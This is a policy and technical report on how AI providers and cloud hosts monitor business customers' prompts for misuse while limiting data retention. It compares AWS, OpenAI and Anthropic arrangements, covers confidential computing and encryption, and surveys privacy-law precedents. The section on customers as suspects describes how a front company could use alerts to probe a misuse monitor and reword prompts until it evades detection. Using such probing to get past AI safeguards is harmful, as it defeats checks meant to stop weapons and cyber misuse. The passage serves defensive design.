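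AWS released the sharing mode at the same time as the models and gave customers' security teams no advance notice. An administrator could block the mode across a whole organisation, but AWS mentioned this only deep in its documentation. AWS's activity records also listed changes to the setting under a different heading from most Bedrock events, so a company's existing alarms could miss an employee switching it on.

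On June 12, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control order unrelated to the retention rule. Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by July 1, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The retention rule remained in place.

### The September revision

On September 1, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5.1 and new safeguards for businesses. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on these Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let a business keep monitoring records in its own cloud storage. Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on its Fable models until the safeguards are ready.

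AWS changed its arrangement at the same time. In its launch post for Fable 5.1, AWS told customers that it would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, that Amazon staff would do any human review, and that it would not share the data with Anthropic. A comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows that AWS removed the clause on transfers to Anthropic from its terms dated September 1. That clause had treated each transfer as the customer's instruction, which would have made it harder for a European customer to blame AWS for an unlawful transfer.

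Anthropic said it made the revision because customers, particularly those in regulated industries, had difficulties with stored data. It did not cite a ruling or an order from a privacy regulator. Some of those difficulties came from contracts and internal policies, so the revision does not show that a 30-day log held by Anthropic was unlawful for every customer.

The temporary ZDR offer was still open after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. It covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but only for eligible customers' internal business applications. Use by the insurer's claims handlers might qualify, but a chatbot for its policyholders probably would not, unless the insurer bought it from a company that had separate terms with Anthropic. Filters still check every request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse.

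Anthropic gives no fixed end date for zero data retention (ZDR), but AWS states on its abuse detection page that eligible customers have it through December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will keep all their traffic to the models for up to 30 days. It plans to let customers hold those records in their own storage under their own encryption keys. If that option isn't ready by January and the companies don't extend the deadline, AWS could begin storing the traffic of a bank that adopted Fable because it stored no data. Such a bank should set its account now to block any model that requires storage.

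### Amazon's retention modes

According to its current user guide, AWS handles these choices through a scale of retention modes. Each mode sets the most retention a customer will allow, and each model requires a minimum.

| Mode | What AWS may do with prompts and outputs |
| --- | --- |
| none | Store nothing and block any model that requires storage |
| default | Follow the model's own policy, which may include storage by AWS for safety but not sharing with the developer |
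| aws_review | Store content and let AWS staff read it, if the model requires human review |
| provider_data_share | The same as aws_review; AWS keeps this older mode so that existing accounts continue to work |

With "aws_review", reviewers can see only prompts sent to models that require storage. Within one project, AWS logs prompts sent to Fable 5 but keeps none sent to Claude Opus 4.8, which does not require storage. A company can reduce the risk of mistakes by creating a separate project for Fable and leaving the rest of its account on "none".

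AWS gives two slightly different accounts of what its staff may read. On its abuse detection page, it limits possible human review to prompts that classifiers have flagged. In its user guide, it says it may review Fable 5 data "on any request". A law firm deciding whether to send privileged documents should ask which statement AWS considers binding.

The modes also apply separately in each AWS Region. Suppose the insurer sets its account to "none" in Frankfurt and a new team later starts work in Dublin. If nobody has configured Dublin, AWS applies each model's default there. For most OpenAI models, that means keeping flagged prompts for up to 30 days. Fable would not run in Dublin, because AWS requires the customer to choose "aws_review" explicitly.

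Administrators can stop anyone in the company from choosing a data retention mode other than "none". AWS presents this as a guarantee that it never retains data, but under its rules, a Region where no mode has been set still uses the model's default, which may not be "none". A cautious company would block the other modes and also set "none" in every Region it uses.

Buyers also need to distinguish Bedrock from the similarly named Claude Platform on AWS. Customers pay for both through AWS, but Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and handles the data that service retains. If an insurer's purchasing department approved "Claude on AWS" without specifying the service, it could have approved either Amazon or Anthropic as the holder of its medical reports.

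### Law, contracts and commercial choices

Sales of Fable 5 in Europe are good evidence that the law does not determine most of these arrangements. AWS and Google both sell the model to European businesses under the GDPR, but Google requires its Fable 5 customers to share logs with Anthropic, while AWS now shares none. Anthropic first demanded 30 days' storage from both, so the difference must come largely from what the companies negotiated and what their customers would accept.

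The law leaves a German hospital or a clinic in Dubai little choice, but a manufacturer that refuses logging of its code is usually following its own policy or its promises to clients.

AI providers also decide which customers can avoid monitoring. OpenAI approves customers for zero data retention, Google exempts those with master agreements, and Anthropic chooses who qualifies for its temporary offer. These decisions may favour large, well-known organisations, which can be reasonable if the provider has verified their identity. But verifying a customer does little to stop someone who has stolen that customer's key.

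The September revision weakened Anthropic's original case for central storage but did not refute it. Anthropic wanted to compare requests across time and accounts. AWS can still do this for its own Fable customers, but it cannot compare their prompts with those of Anthropic's direct customers. If a campaign uses both routes, Anthropic no longer receives the prompts sent through AWS. This is a realistic concern because the networks in the distillation case bought access both directly and through cloud hosts.

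Some of that loss may be recoverable by agreement. AWS promises not to share prompts and outputs, but that promise does not rule out sending Anthropic a safety signal when an account has triggered several severe alerts. The privacy and secrecy limits on such signals would still apply.

The table compares the main arrangements in late 2026. The last column is inferred from who holds the records and does not measure how much misuse goes undetected.

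| Service | Who holds the misuse records | Who reviews them | What the model's developer sees | Comparisons lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI direct, default logs | OpenAI | OpenAI | Logged prompts and outputs | With prompts sent through cloud hosts that do not share them |
| OpenAI direct, regional storage with modified abuse monitoring or ZDR | Nobody keeps the text, with exceptions for some images and files | Automated checks as requests arrive | Text during processing, plus system data | Between prompts in separate conversations or accounts |
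| OpenAI models on Microsoft, default logs | Microsoft, in the customer's geography | Automated systems, then Microsoft staff, who are in the EEA for deployments there | Nothing | Between prompts in different geographies, and with OpenAI's direct customers |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | Nobody keeps the text | Automated systems | Nothing | Between the texts of earlier and later prompts |
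| OpenAI flagship models on Google Cloud, default logs | Google, in the United States | Google staff, and automated tools from Google and model developers | Possibly the logs, through automated tools | With OpenAI's direct customers, unless OpenAI can combine the records |
| Google's ordinary models, standard online terms | Google, in the customer's region | Google | Suspicious prompts, since Google is the developer | With earlier prompts that did not look suspicious |
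| Fable direct from Anthropic, or on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Automated systems, then a small group of approved staff | All logged text, though staff can open it only through controlled access | With prompts on Bedrock |
| Fable on Bedrock | AWS, in the Region that processed the request | Automated systems and AWS staff | No prompts or outputs | With Anthropic's direct customers and other hosts |
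| Fable on Bedrock, temporary ZDR | Nobody keeps the text | Automated checks as requests arrive | No prompts or outputs | Between prompts in separate conversations or accounts |
| Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google, in the customer's region | Google staff, and automated tools from Google and Anthropic | Data that the customer must agree to share | With prompts on Bedrock |

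## Monitoring that leaves the records with the customer

After customers objected to AI companies storing their prompts for 30 days, OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a form of customer-held monitoring, in which the customer keeps the records and the provider's software analyses them. Both companies still want to compare requests over time, but they differ on who should be told about a suspicious pattern.

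### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026 and began a phased rollout on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's account of OpenAI's implementation guide. The system serves businesses that build on OpenAI's models. It does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

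Suppose the Frankfurt insurer combines this system with zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's filters check each request as before, and most exchanges leave no record. If a classifier flags an exchange for closer inspection, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to storage that the insurer rents from Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and Convective reports that the insurer is not allowed to set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location, but no copy of the record.

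Automated systems then examine related records together. When they find a risk, OpenAI receives a safety signal giving its category and severity. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act against the account. The insurer gets the full alert and can look up the exchange in its own systems. OpenAI's staff do not see the text unless the insurer sends it to them, either to appeal or to explain what its employee was doing.

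When customer-managed keys are switched on, OpenAI cannot decrypt a record with its own key alone. Convective's wording implies that the customer has to turn this feature on. An insurer that left the feature off would still hold the records but would depend more on OpenAI's promise not to read them.

Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", uses the same processing but keeps the records on OpenAI's machines. In August OpenAI said that its staff would have no copy of the customer's keys for such storage and so could not read the content. According to its current data page, people may review the content if the law requires it. These statements could both be accurate if the software can release text under a legal order, or if some customers do not hold their own keys. A customer worried about American courts should ask OpenAI which explanation applies.

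Private Retention also supports fewer features than ordinary ZDR. It covers three of the interfaces that connect a customer's software to OpenAI's models, while ordinary ZDR also covers image generation, transcription and live speech.

Keeping only selected exchanges limits what the system can find later. Suppose a hacking project consists of 40 requests, each too innocent-looking for a classifier to refer, and the hypothetical sampling rate is 1%. There is about a 6% chance that the store will contain at least two of the 40 requests, the minimum for any comparison. At a rate of 10%, the chance is about 92%, but the customer also stores a tenth of all its innocent traffic.

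### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic offers its system as three separate options: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption under the customer's keys, and fully automated review. A customer that chose only the first would hold its own logs, but Anthropic's reviewers might still be able to read them.

If the insurer takes all three, records of its use go to its own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own access rules and audit log. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of these records, in which new records replace old ones. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Alerts go directly to the insurer, whose staff investigate. Wells Fargo, one of the banks Anthropic consulted, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

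This probably gives the software more to compare than OpenAI's selected records do, but it also leaves the customer with a larger store of sensitive text to protect. The payments company Stripe, for example, expects to keep its conversation logs in its own Amazon account. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the cloud host bills the customer for storage and for each read by the software.

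Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* explains how customers can cut off Anthropic's access to data it stores by disabling the encryption key. The key stays in the customer's key service, and Anthropic's software can use it to read the text while it is enabled. Once the customer disables it, Anthropic loses the ability to decrypt the data within about an hour. The key protects only data written after it takes effect, and Anthropic can preserve some data outside the key's protection. Customers cannot replace a key once they have attached it, and if they delete it, nobody can recover the records.

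The rollout is less advanced than OpenAI's, or at least less clearly documented. In late November, Anthropic's support page for its most capable models still described the system as arriving in phases from the fall. But *API and data retention*, a page for developers, lists it among three arrangements Anthropic "now offers". The most likely explanation is that some customers have it and others are waiting under the temporary ZDR offer.

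### Who hears about an alert

| | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Private Retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What someone keeps | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sample selects | Flagged exchanges and a sample | A rolling window of traffic |
| Where | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | OpenAI's storage | The customer's Amazon, Microsoft or Google storage |
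| Whose keys | OpenAI's, plus the customer's if switched on | The customer's, in the August design | The customer's |
| What reads the text | Automated systems | Automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| What the provider's staff learn | Category and severity | Category and severity | Anthropic has announced no signal to itself |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer | The customer |
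| Who can suspend the account | OpenAI | OpenAI | Probably Anthropic, on other evidence |

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report from August, Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. His description of Anthropic applied to its 30-day rule. About a week later, Anthropic went further than OpenAI with a design that lets the customer hold both the case and the alert.

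Under the temporary ZDR offer, Anthropic's filters and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, and the permanent system would probably keep them. If so, Anthropic could still see that an account kept triggering blocks and suspend it. But Anthropic might never learn of a pattern that appeared only when the software compared stored records, because that alert goes to the customer. The announcement does not say what happens if the customer ignores the alert.

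OpenAI, by contrast, will know that something serious may be happening at the insurer, but will have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer knowing only the category and severity of the suspected problem.

### Software still has to read the text

Both systems have to decrypt stored prompts to judge them, so encryption doesn't protect the records during analysis. The insurer therefore needs to know where the analysis happens as well as where the records are stored. If the analysis runs on an American company's machines in the United States, the GDPR's transfer rules apply even though the log is still stored in Frankfurt. Anthropic warns customers that their cloud host may charge for "data egress", meaning data leaving its storage, so at least some of the analysis may run elsewhere. The insurer should have the processing location written into its contract.

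Confidential computing can reduce how much a customer has to trust the company running the analysis. A processor with this feature sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with keys that the machine's owner cannot normally extract. Before any data arrive, the processor takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it. In a check called remote attestation, the customer's key service releases the decryption key only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches one on a list of approved programs.

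In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that these techniques give stronger guarantees than a company's policy can. OpenAI's August preview described encryption and control of keys but did not mention attestation, so customers should not assume it promised this.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) compared language models running on Nvidia's data-centre chips with the protection on and off. The protection slowed most typical requests by less than 7% and had almost no effect on larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the graphics chip. A provider could therefore run a capable misuse monitor this way with little loss of speed. The benchmark measured only speed, not whether anyone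 could break the protection.

Chuang and colleagues did break it the following year. In *TEE.fail* (2025), they used a device built for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory to extract the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their fingerprints. On AMD machines, they recovered signing keys from software running inside the protected memory. Someone with the Intel keys can fake an attestation and get the customer's key service to release its key to an unprotected machine. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers but not a cloud host's technicians or a government that can enter the building.

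Even a sound attestation shows only which program is running, and the customer also needs to know what that program does. A provider has good reason not to publish its misuse classifiers, since attackers would study them. Outside auditors could instead inspect the classifier, while the provider publishes the much simpler code that controls what can leave the protected area.

That outer code can limit leaks to a known amount. Suppose it allows eight categories and four levels of severity, or 32 possible signals, so that each signal carries at most five bits of information. A medical report of 2,000 characters is about 16,000 bits, so a rogue classifier would need about 3,200 alerts to encode and send it. A cap on the number of alerts would prevent this, but the provider would also have to control their timing, which can carry information too.

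Maintenance is harder because every update changes the program's fingerprint, and a provider may need to update a classifier within hours of discovering a new jailbreak. Some customers will run old versions if they have to approve each update first, but approving updates automatically means trusting the provider again. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems, along with incidents, appeals and where to draw the boundary of trust.

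Homomorphic encryption, a stricter technique, lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting them. The insurer would encrypt a prompt, and the provider would run its classifier on the encrypted version and return an encrypted result. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang et al., 2024) did this with BERT, a small language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt for classifying text. One run on graphics chips took 37.3 seconds and 164 megabytes of communication, whereas ordinary filters finish fast enough that users barely notice them.

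So a provider could use homomorphic encryption to recheck a few suspicious prompts with a small classifier. The result does not extend to a monitor that reads 30 prompts together and reasons about them. In experiments by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, such a monitor worked much better with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is more than 600 times the size of the standard BERT. In *PUMA*, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter model with a related method, in which three computers each hold a share of the data that is meaningless on its own. The model took about five minutes to produce one token, roughly a short word, so a 20-token verdict would take well over an hour. Newer chips and methods will have shortened these times, but practical monitoring would require a very large reduction.

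Another drawback of homomorphic encryption for misuse monitoring is that the result is encrypted under the customer's key, so the customer is the first to read the assessment of its own conduct and can decline to share it. To prevent this, the parties would have to split the key in advance so that the provider could decrypt the result and nothing else.

### When the customer is the suspect

Customer-held monitoring works best when an honest company has had its credentials stolen. If Anthropic's software flags hacking requests from an insurer's account at three in the morning, the insurer can check whether the employee whose key was used was at work, ask what they were doing and cancel the key. Anthropic could do none of that as quickly. The insurer has much the same advantages if it wants to catch a dishonest employee.

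An intruder who takes over the account that holds the logs could read the alerts, delete the evidence or disable the encryption key. OpenAI's index offers some protection if OpenAI checks it against storage, because a record that is listed but missing would be suspicious. Customers can also keep the log in a separate account with different administrators, and use cloud storage that blocks deletion before a set date.

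The worst case is a company set up to misuse the model. Anthropic's alert would go straight to the people misusing it, who could switch accounts or rewrite their prompts until the alerts stopped, and so learn which attacks the monitor could detect. With OpenAI's signal, the customer isn't the only one who knows about the alert, because OpenAI is notified too. But the customer could still use the alerts to test the monitor, since OpenAI also plans to give customers the full alert.

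Both companies decide which customers are eligible, and this should exclude most such fronts. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation case would presumably have failed any serious check. But a software company that passes may have thousands of users whom the AI provider has never examined. Anthropic plans to support such companies, and OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for their users' conduct. The quality of monitoring then depends on whether the software company is willing to investigate its own paying customers.

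A provider could deal with this by sending different alerts to different recipients. The customer might be told immediately about stolen credentials, because it is the victim. For suspected weapons work, the provider could receive the category and severity first and have a short period to decide whether telling the customer would help a suspect. The banks would then not get everything they wanted, and a contract would need to define narrowly the cases in which the provider is alerted first.

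### False alarms without the evidence

Serious misuse is rare, so most alerts about it will be wrong even if the monitor is good. Suppose attackers control ten of 10,000 business accounts, and a monitor flags 90% of those ten and 1% of the rest. It produces nine correct alerts and about 100 false ones. If OpenAI saw only the categories and severities of these alerts and suspended every flagged account, about one suspension in twelve would be correct.

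The provider can ask the customers instead. This works well if the attackers are thieves using stolen keys, because the victims have good reason to confirm the alert. If the ten accounts belong to the attackers themselves, all 109 customers will reply that nothing is wrong. A severity score doesn't help much, because it measures how harmful the activity would be if the classifier were right.

In the earlier example, a hospital's discharge letter about pesticide poisoning resembled weapons research. The hospital's own doctor could clear the alert in a minute, but OpenAI would have only the hospital's word that the letter was harmless. OpenAI allows the hospital to share the letter as proof, but a German hospital might commit an offence by doing so. It could therefore face suspension with no lawful way to present its best evidence. Removing the patient's name might not be enough to make sharing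 the letter lawful.

Such a dispute can be settled without sending the letter abroad. A second, more capable model could read the flagged record inside a confidential computer and confirm or withdraw the alert. This would remove the obvious mistakes, though the second model might repeat the first one's errors if the two had similar training. The customer and provider could also agree on an independent reviewer bound by the same secrecy rules as the hospital. For a bank, the reviewer might work at an audit firm with which the bank already shares confidential files.

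By default, Anthropic uses a small set of approved reviewers, who can open flagged conversations only through a controlled route, and it logs each access in a record they cannot alter. Customers who choose fully automated review give up this outside check on the software. Anthropic also loses corrected mistakes that it could use to improve its classifiers. Customers could return a short verdict on each alert, such as "authorised security test", but a provider would need to guard against dishonest verdicts before relying on them.

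### Patterns across customers

Both announcements mention misuse coordinated across accounts, but neither says whether the systems compare accounts belonging to different customers. A large bank may have hundreds of accounts, and a system could usefully look for a thief moving between them without touching anyone else's data. An attacker who splits a project between the Frankfurt insurer and a shipping firm in Singapore is much harder to catch, because each company keeps half of the records in its own storage under its own key.

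OpenAI might receive a "cyber, severe" signal from both the insurer and the shipping firm in the same week, but many unrelated customers could produce the same pair of signals. Under Anthropic's design as announced, each company would receive a flag without knowing about the other's, and Anthropic might receive neither. Anthropic could still connect the two cases through sign-in and billing records. If the attacker had kept those records from revealing a link, someone would have to compare the records stored with the two companies.

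Private set intersection is a way for two parties to find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Imagine that AWS and Anthropic each have a list of network addresses linked to suspicious accounts. In one common version:

1. Both companies convert each address *x* into a number *H(x)* by the same public formula.
2. AWS raises its numbers to a secret power *a*, and Anthropic raises its own to a secret power *b*. They exchange the results.
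3. Each raises the numbers it received to its own secret power. An address on both lists now appears as *H(x)*<sup>ab</sup> on both sides, because the order of the powers makes no difference.
4. The companies compare the results. Matches are visible, and with suitable numbers neither company can work back to the other's remaining addresses.

Exchanging the values of *H(x)* alone would not be safe, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and a computer can run them all through the public formula and compare the results. Raising each value to a secret power prevents this.

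Private matching is fast. *Blazing Fast PSI from Improved OKVS and Subfield VOLE* (Raghuraman and Rindal, 2022) reports comparing two lists of about a million entries each in 0.37 seconds, using a newer method than the one above and exchanging roughly 25 megabytes. The timing assumes both parties follow the rules. A party that fills its list with guesses can still learn which of them are on the other party's list, so real systems must limit how many entries a party may submit and how often.

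Google has used a related method on a large scale. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas et al., 2019) describes a browser extension that checked each login against more than 4 billion stolen credentials without revealing the login to Google. Of 21 million logins by nearly 670,000 users, 1.5% involved stolen credentials. AI providers could check for leaked access keys in a similar way, which may be the most immediately useful application of private matching to AI misuse.

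This comparison suits keys and addresses because they match exactly. An attacker can defeat it by rewording a prompt or changing networks. Methods for matching similar items exist, but they take more computation and would produce false matches between, say, two hospitals using the same discharge template. A match also shows only that two customers share an indicator, and thousands of innocent people can use one network address.

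A light form of homomorphic encryption is enough for computing totals. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that four regional stores each hold 3 flagged requests from the same group. With the 1999 Paillier scheme, each store can encrypt its count, and multiplying the four encrypted counts gives the encrypted total, which the key holder decrypts to get 12. Either the key holder must never see the four separate ciphertexts, or the stores can split the key among themselves so that none of them can decrypt alone.

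Adding four encrypted counts takes almost no time, so computing time is not a reason to avoid sharing them. It is harder to know that all four counts refer to the same group, and the identifier that links them will usually be personal data under the GDPR.

### Duties that move to the customer

Leaving the records with the customer shifts some legal duties between companies more than it removes them. Anthropic calls itself the data processor for models it sells directly and through some cloud services, while the cloud host has that role on Bedrock. Anthropic's description is more convincing when the insurer stores the records, controls access to them and investigates the alerts. But Anthropic still chooses what its software looks for, and OpenAI sets a minimum time that the customer must keep the records. A regulator could find that each company decided part of the purpose or the means of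 the processing.

The insurer therefore needs its own justification for keeping medical reports in a misuse log, which it didn't need under ordinary ZDR because there was no log. If a patient successfully demands erasure after ten days, the insurer must be able to delete that record despite OpenAI's 30-day rule, and it should confirm before signing that it can. It must also tell claimants about the monitoring, protect the log and include it in any impact assessment.

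The designs protect professional secrecy better. A German hospital has a better case that it has disclosed nothing if no employee of the provider can open the text, and confidential computing would strengthen that case. An American hospital still needs a business associate agreement. When a bank's prompts contain inside information, sending flags only to the bank's own cleared staff means that no outsider reads it.

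Some data localization laws, such as the United Arab Emirates' health data law, cover processing as well as storage. Under these laws, leaving the records with the customer is not enough, because the monitoring software must also run in the country.

OpenAI and Anthropic both name storage services owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so a log moved there is still held by an American company. Encrypting the log with the insurer's own key gives some protection against an order served on the host, but less if the provider's software can use that key at any time. With attestation, the insurer could refuse the key to any version of that software altered to copy out the text, as long as neither the host nor the provider controls the key service.

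A customer's opponents in a lawsuit can also request its log. A law firm that used ZDR had no stored prompts for anyone to request. With customer-held monitoring, it may have 30 days of them, and if it expects a lawsuit, it may have to stop deleting the relevant ones. Privilege will protect some of these records, but the firm would have to review them and argue that it applies.

The insurer would also need its works council's agreement before switching on either system if it could trace the alerts to individual employees.

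Gogia told CBINEWS that zero data retention shifts the work of investigating misuse to the customer. Wells Fargo can do that work because it already has staff who investigate insider threats and are cleared to read sensitive files. A clinic with ten employees may have nobody who can tell a jailbreak from a badly worded question, or who reads security alerts on weekends. The clinic could hire a security firm to investigate, but then another outside company would be reading its patients' records.

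## What happened when privacy law narrowed detection in other fields

AI companies have published little about how much misuse they miss when prompts stay in one region or with the customer. Older disputes over child abuse images, domain names, corporate security and bank payments provide indirect evidence. In each, investigators warned that privacy or localization rules would leave them unable to detect wrongdoing. Most available figures count reports, leads or investigators' complaints, which can change without any change in the number of victims.

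### Scanning private messages for child abuse images

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 bars companies from monitoring electronic communications without users' consent unless a law makes an exception. For years the directive covered traditional telecoms services but not messaging apps or webmail, whose operators had to satisfy only the GDPR. Many of these operators voluntarily scanned for child sexual abuse material, often by hashing, in which software converts each image into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images.

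On 21 December 2020, a new definition of communications services brought these operators under the directive. They could no longer rely on the GDPR alone to justify scanning, according to the regulation printed in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo said publicly that they would continue scanning.

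Companies send much of what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit that passes reports to police around the world. NCMEC (2022) counted 46% fewer reports about the EU in the first three weeks after the change and 58% fewer over 18 weeks. In 2021 it made 555,831 reports available to EU countries, down from 1,046,350 in 2020, while reports worldwide rose by 35%. If EU reports had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 1.4 million, so the actual number was roughly 61% lower than expected.

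Because the drop was sudden and came while reports elsewhere were rising, the legal change is the most likely cause of much of it. NCMEC acknowledges that other factors may have contributed, and the legal change explains the later months less well. A temporary exemption allowed scanning again from 2 August 2021, but the decline continued through the end of the year, according to NCMEC's policy summary *Briefly*. Companies may have been slow to restart scanning. The European Commission had trouble assessing the exemption's effect because companies reported their scanning inconsistently.

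Some of the lost reports would have been of little use to police. BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a German government and police release, counts 205,728 NCMEC reports in 2024, of which 106,353 concerned something criminal under German law. Swiss police put the share lower, at just under 10%. NCMEC checked the images itself and disputed this, estimating that at least 63% of the image reports it sent to Switzerland in 2020 contained graphic abuse.

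None of these figures measures how many more children were abused in 2021. But EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* says that up to 80% of child abuse investigations begin with company reports, so a long halt in scanning would probably cause the police to miss cases. The harm would be greater if the missing reports concerned new victims than if they concerned copies of images the police already had.

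### The 2026 lapse

The exemption expired on 3 April 2026. The European Parliament had wanted a shorter and narrower extension than the Commission proposed, and when talks with the member states failed, it rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228 (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026). The German federal police (BKA) had warned that reports would fall drastically.

No such fall followed the lapse. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reported in June that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC. The numbers had dipped slightly, but the BKA said they often fluctuated and that it could not establish a concrete link with the lapse.

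The lapse was a poor test of what scanning achieves, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning. They relied on other legal grounds, including the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. The conservative EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* claims that the lapse barred companies from flagging material and created an unprecedented blind spot. The German figures contradict the claim about a blind spot, at least for Germany. The directive applied in both 2020 and 2026, but in 2020 the company that had sent NCMEC most of its reports stopped scanning messages. Companies' decisions under legal uncertainty mattered at least as much as the law.

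Parliament voted on the exemption again in July under a procedure that required 360 votes to reject it. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) reports that 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection, so the exemption survived. It applies from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

Opponents of scanning dispute that a return to more reports means better protection. More than 800 scientists and researchers questioned the technology's reliability in an open letter described in Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027*. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament, told AFP that police should instead investigate actual suspects undercover and remove publicly accessible abuse material at its source (CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse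 detection powers* (2026)). Those methods avoid searching everyone's messages, but they would miss an unknown offender who shares images only in private.

The closest AI equivalent to the 2020 gap is a provider switching off its filters altogether, which neither data residency nor ZDR requires. A hash match also needs only one image. The 58% fall is therefore a poor estimate of what a provider would lose by keeping its filters running but storing prompts in separate regions.

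### Whether ePrivacy rules cover chatbots

The rules that caused the gap apply to services that let a limited number of people exchange information and choose who receives it. Someone using Claude or ChatGPT is writing to software, and the intended recipient is the company that runs it. The rules therefore probably do not cover an ordinary chatbot conversation, so the provider would have to satisfy only the GDPR, as messaging companies did before December 2020.

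Prompts to an AI assistant arguably count as interpersonal communications under EU law, because a recital in the telecoms code includes communications with companies if a human is involved on at least one side. The argument is weaker when the company inspecting the message is also its recipient, because it is not intercepting anyone else's correspondence. But if friends add an AI assistant to a group chat, their messages to one another are clearly interpersonal. A separate ePrivacy rule, best known for requiring consent to cookies, covers reading information on a person's device. A provider that moved its misuse filter onto users' laptops to avoid collecting prompts could be subject to that rule.

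If ePrivacy rules did cover an AI service, the exemption would help it very little. The exemption allows scanning only for child sexual abuse, not for cyberattacks or weapons. Software that scans text must detect suspicious patterns without being able to "deduce the substance of the content", which would rule out a language model that reads a conversation to work out what the user wants. A person must also confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image of abuse before the company reports it, so a service that bars human review could not meet the conditions.

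### The US duty to report

OpenAI's exception to zero data retention for suspected child abuse images reflects American law. Section 2258A of the US criminal code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible once they actually know about it. Since 2024 they have had to preserve the reported material for a year instead of 90 days. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence.

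The statute does not require providers to search for abuse material. OpenAI chooses to scan for it, and the law then dictates what the company must do with what it finds. A provider with no image filter would have few reports to make, however much of this material passed through its service.

OpenAI's reports show how much the numbers depend on a company's products and effort. It sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. Over that year it gained users, added more ways to upload images and expanded its capacity to review them, so the increase is weak evidence that abuse itself grew.

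Reporting a European user also transfers personal data to the United States. The EU exemption requires messaging companies to publish which GDPR ground they use for such transfers, and an AI company would need a ground too.

### Domain owners' names

Until May 2018, public records known as WHOIS usually listed the name, postal address, email address and phone number of whoever had registered an internet domain. Security researchers used these records to find related domains. A researcher who found one fake banking site could search for every other domain registered with the same email address and warn people about those domains before the criminals used them.

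ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, concluded that publishing domain owners' full details would conflict with the GDPR. From 25 May 2018 it allowed the companies that sell domains to hide personal details, but still required them to collect those details and disclose them on reasonable request. *From WHOIS to WHOWAS* (Lu et al., 2021) examined 1.2 billion records and found that over 85% of the large providers studied hid European owners' details at scale. More than 60% also hid the details of owners outside Europe. Many companies found it easier to apply one rule to everybody than to work out whom the GDPR protected.

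APWG and M3AAWG, two industry groups that fight online abuse, surveyed 277 users of the records in 2021. Two-thirds said they had become worse at detecting malicious domains, and 94% said the missing details made it harder to tie domains to particular actors. In an earlier survey of 327 users, conducted in 2018, respondents reported similar problems and frequent refusals when investigators asked for hidden data.

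These opinions come from volunteers, many of whom wanted the records reopened. The opinions are good evidence that investigations slowed, and the volunteers' near-unanimous view on linking is hard to dismiss. But they do not measure how many more people lost money to phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or payments.

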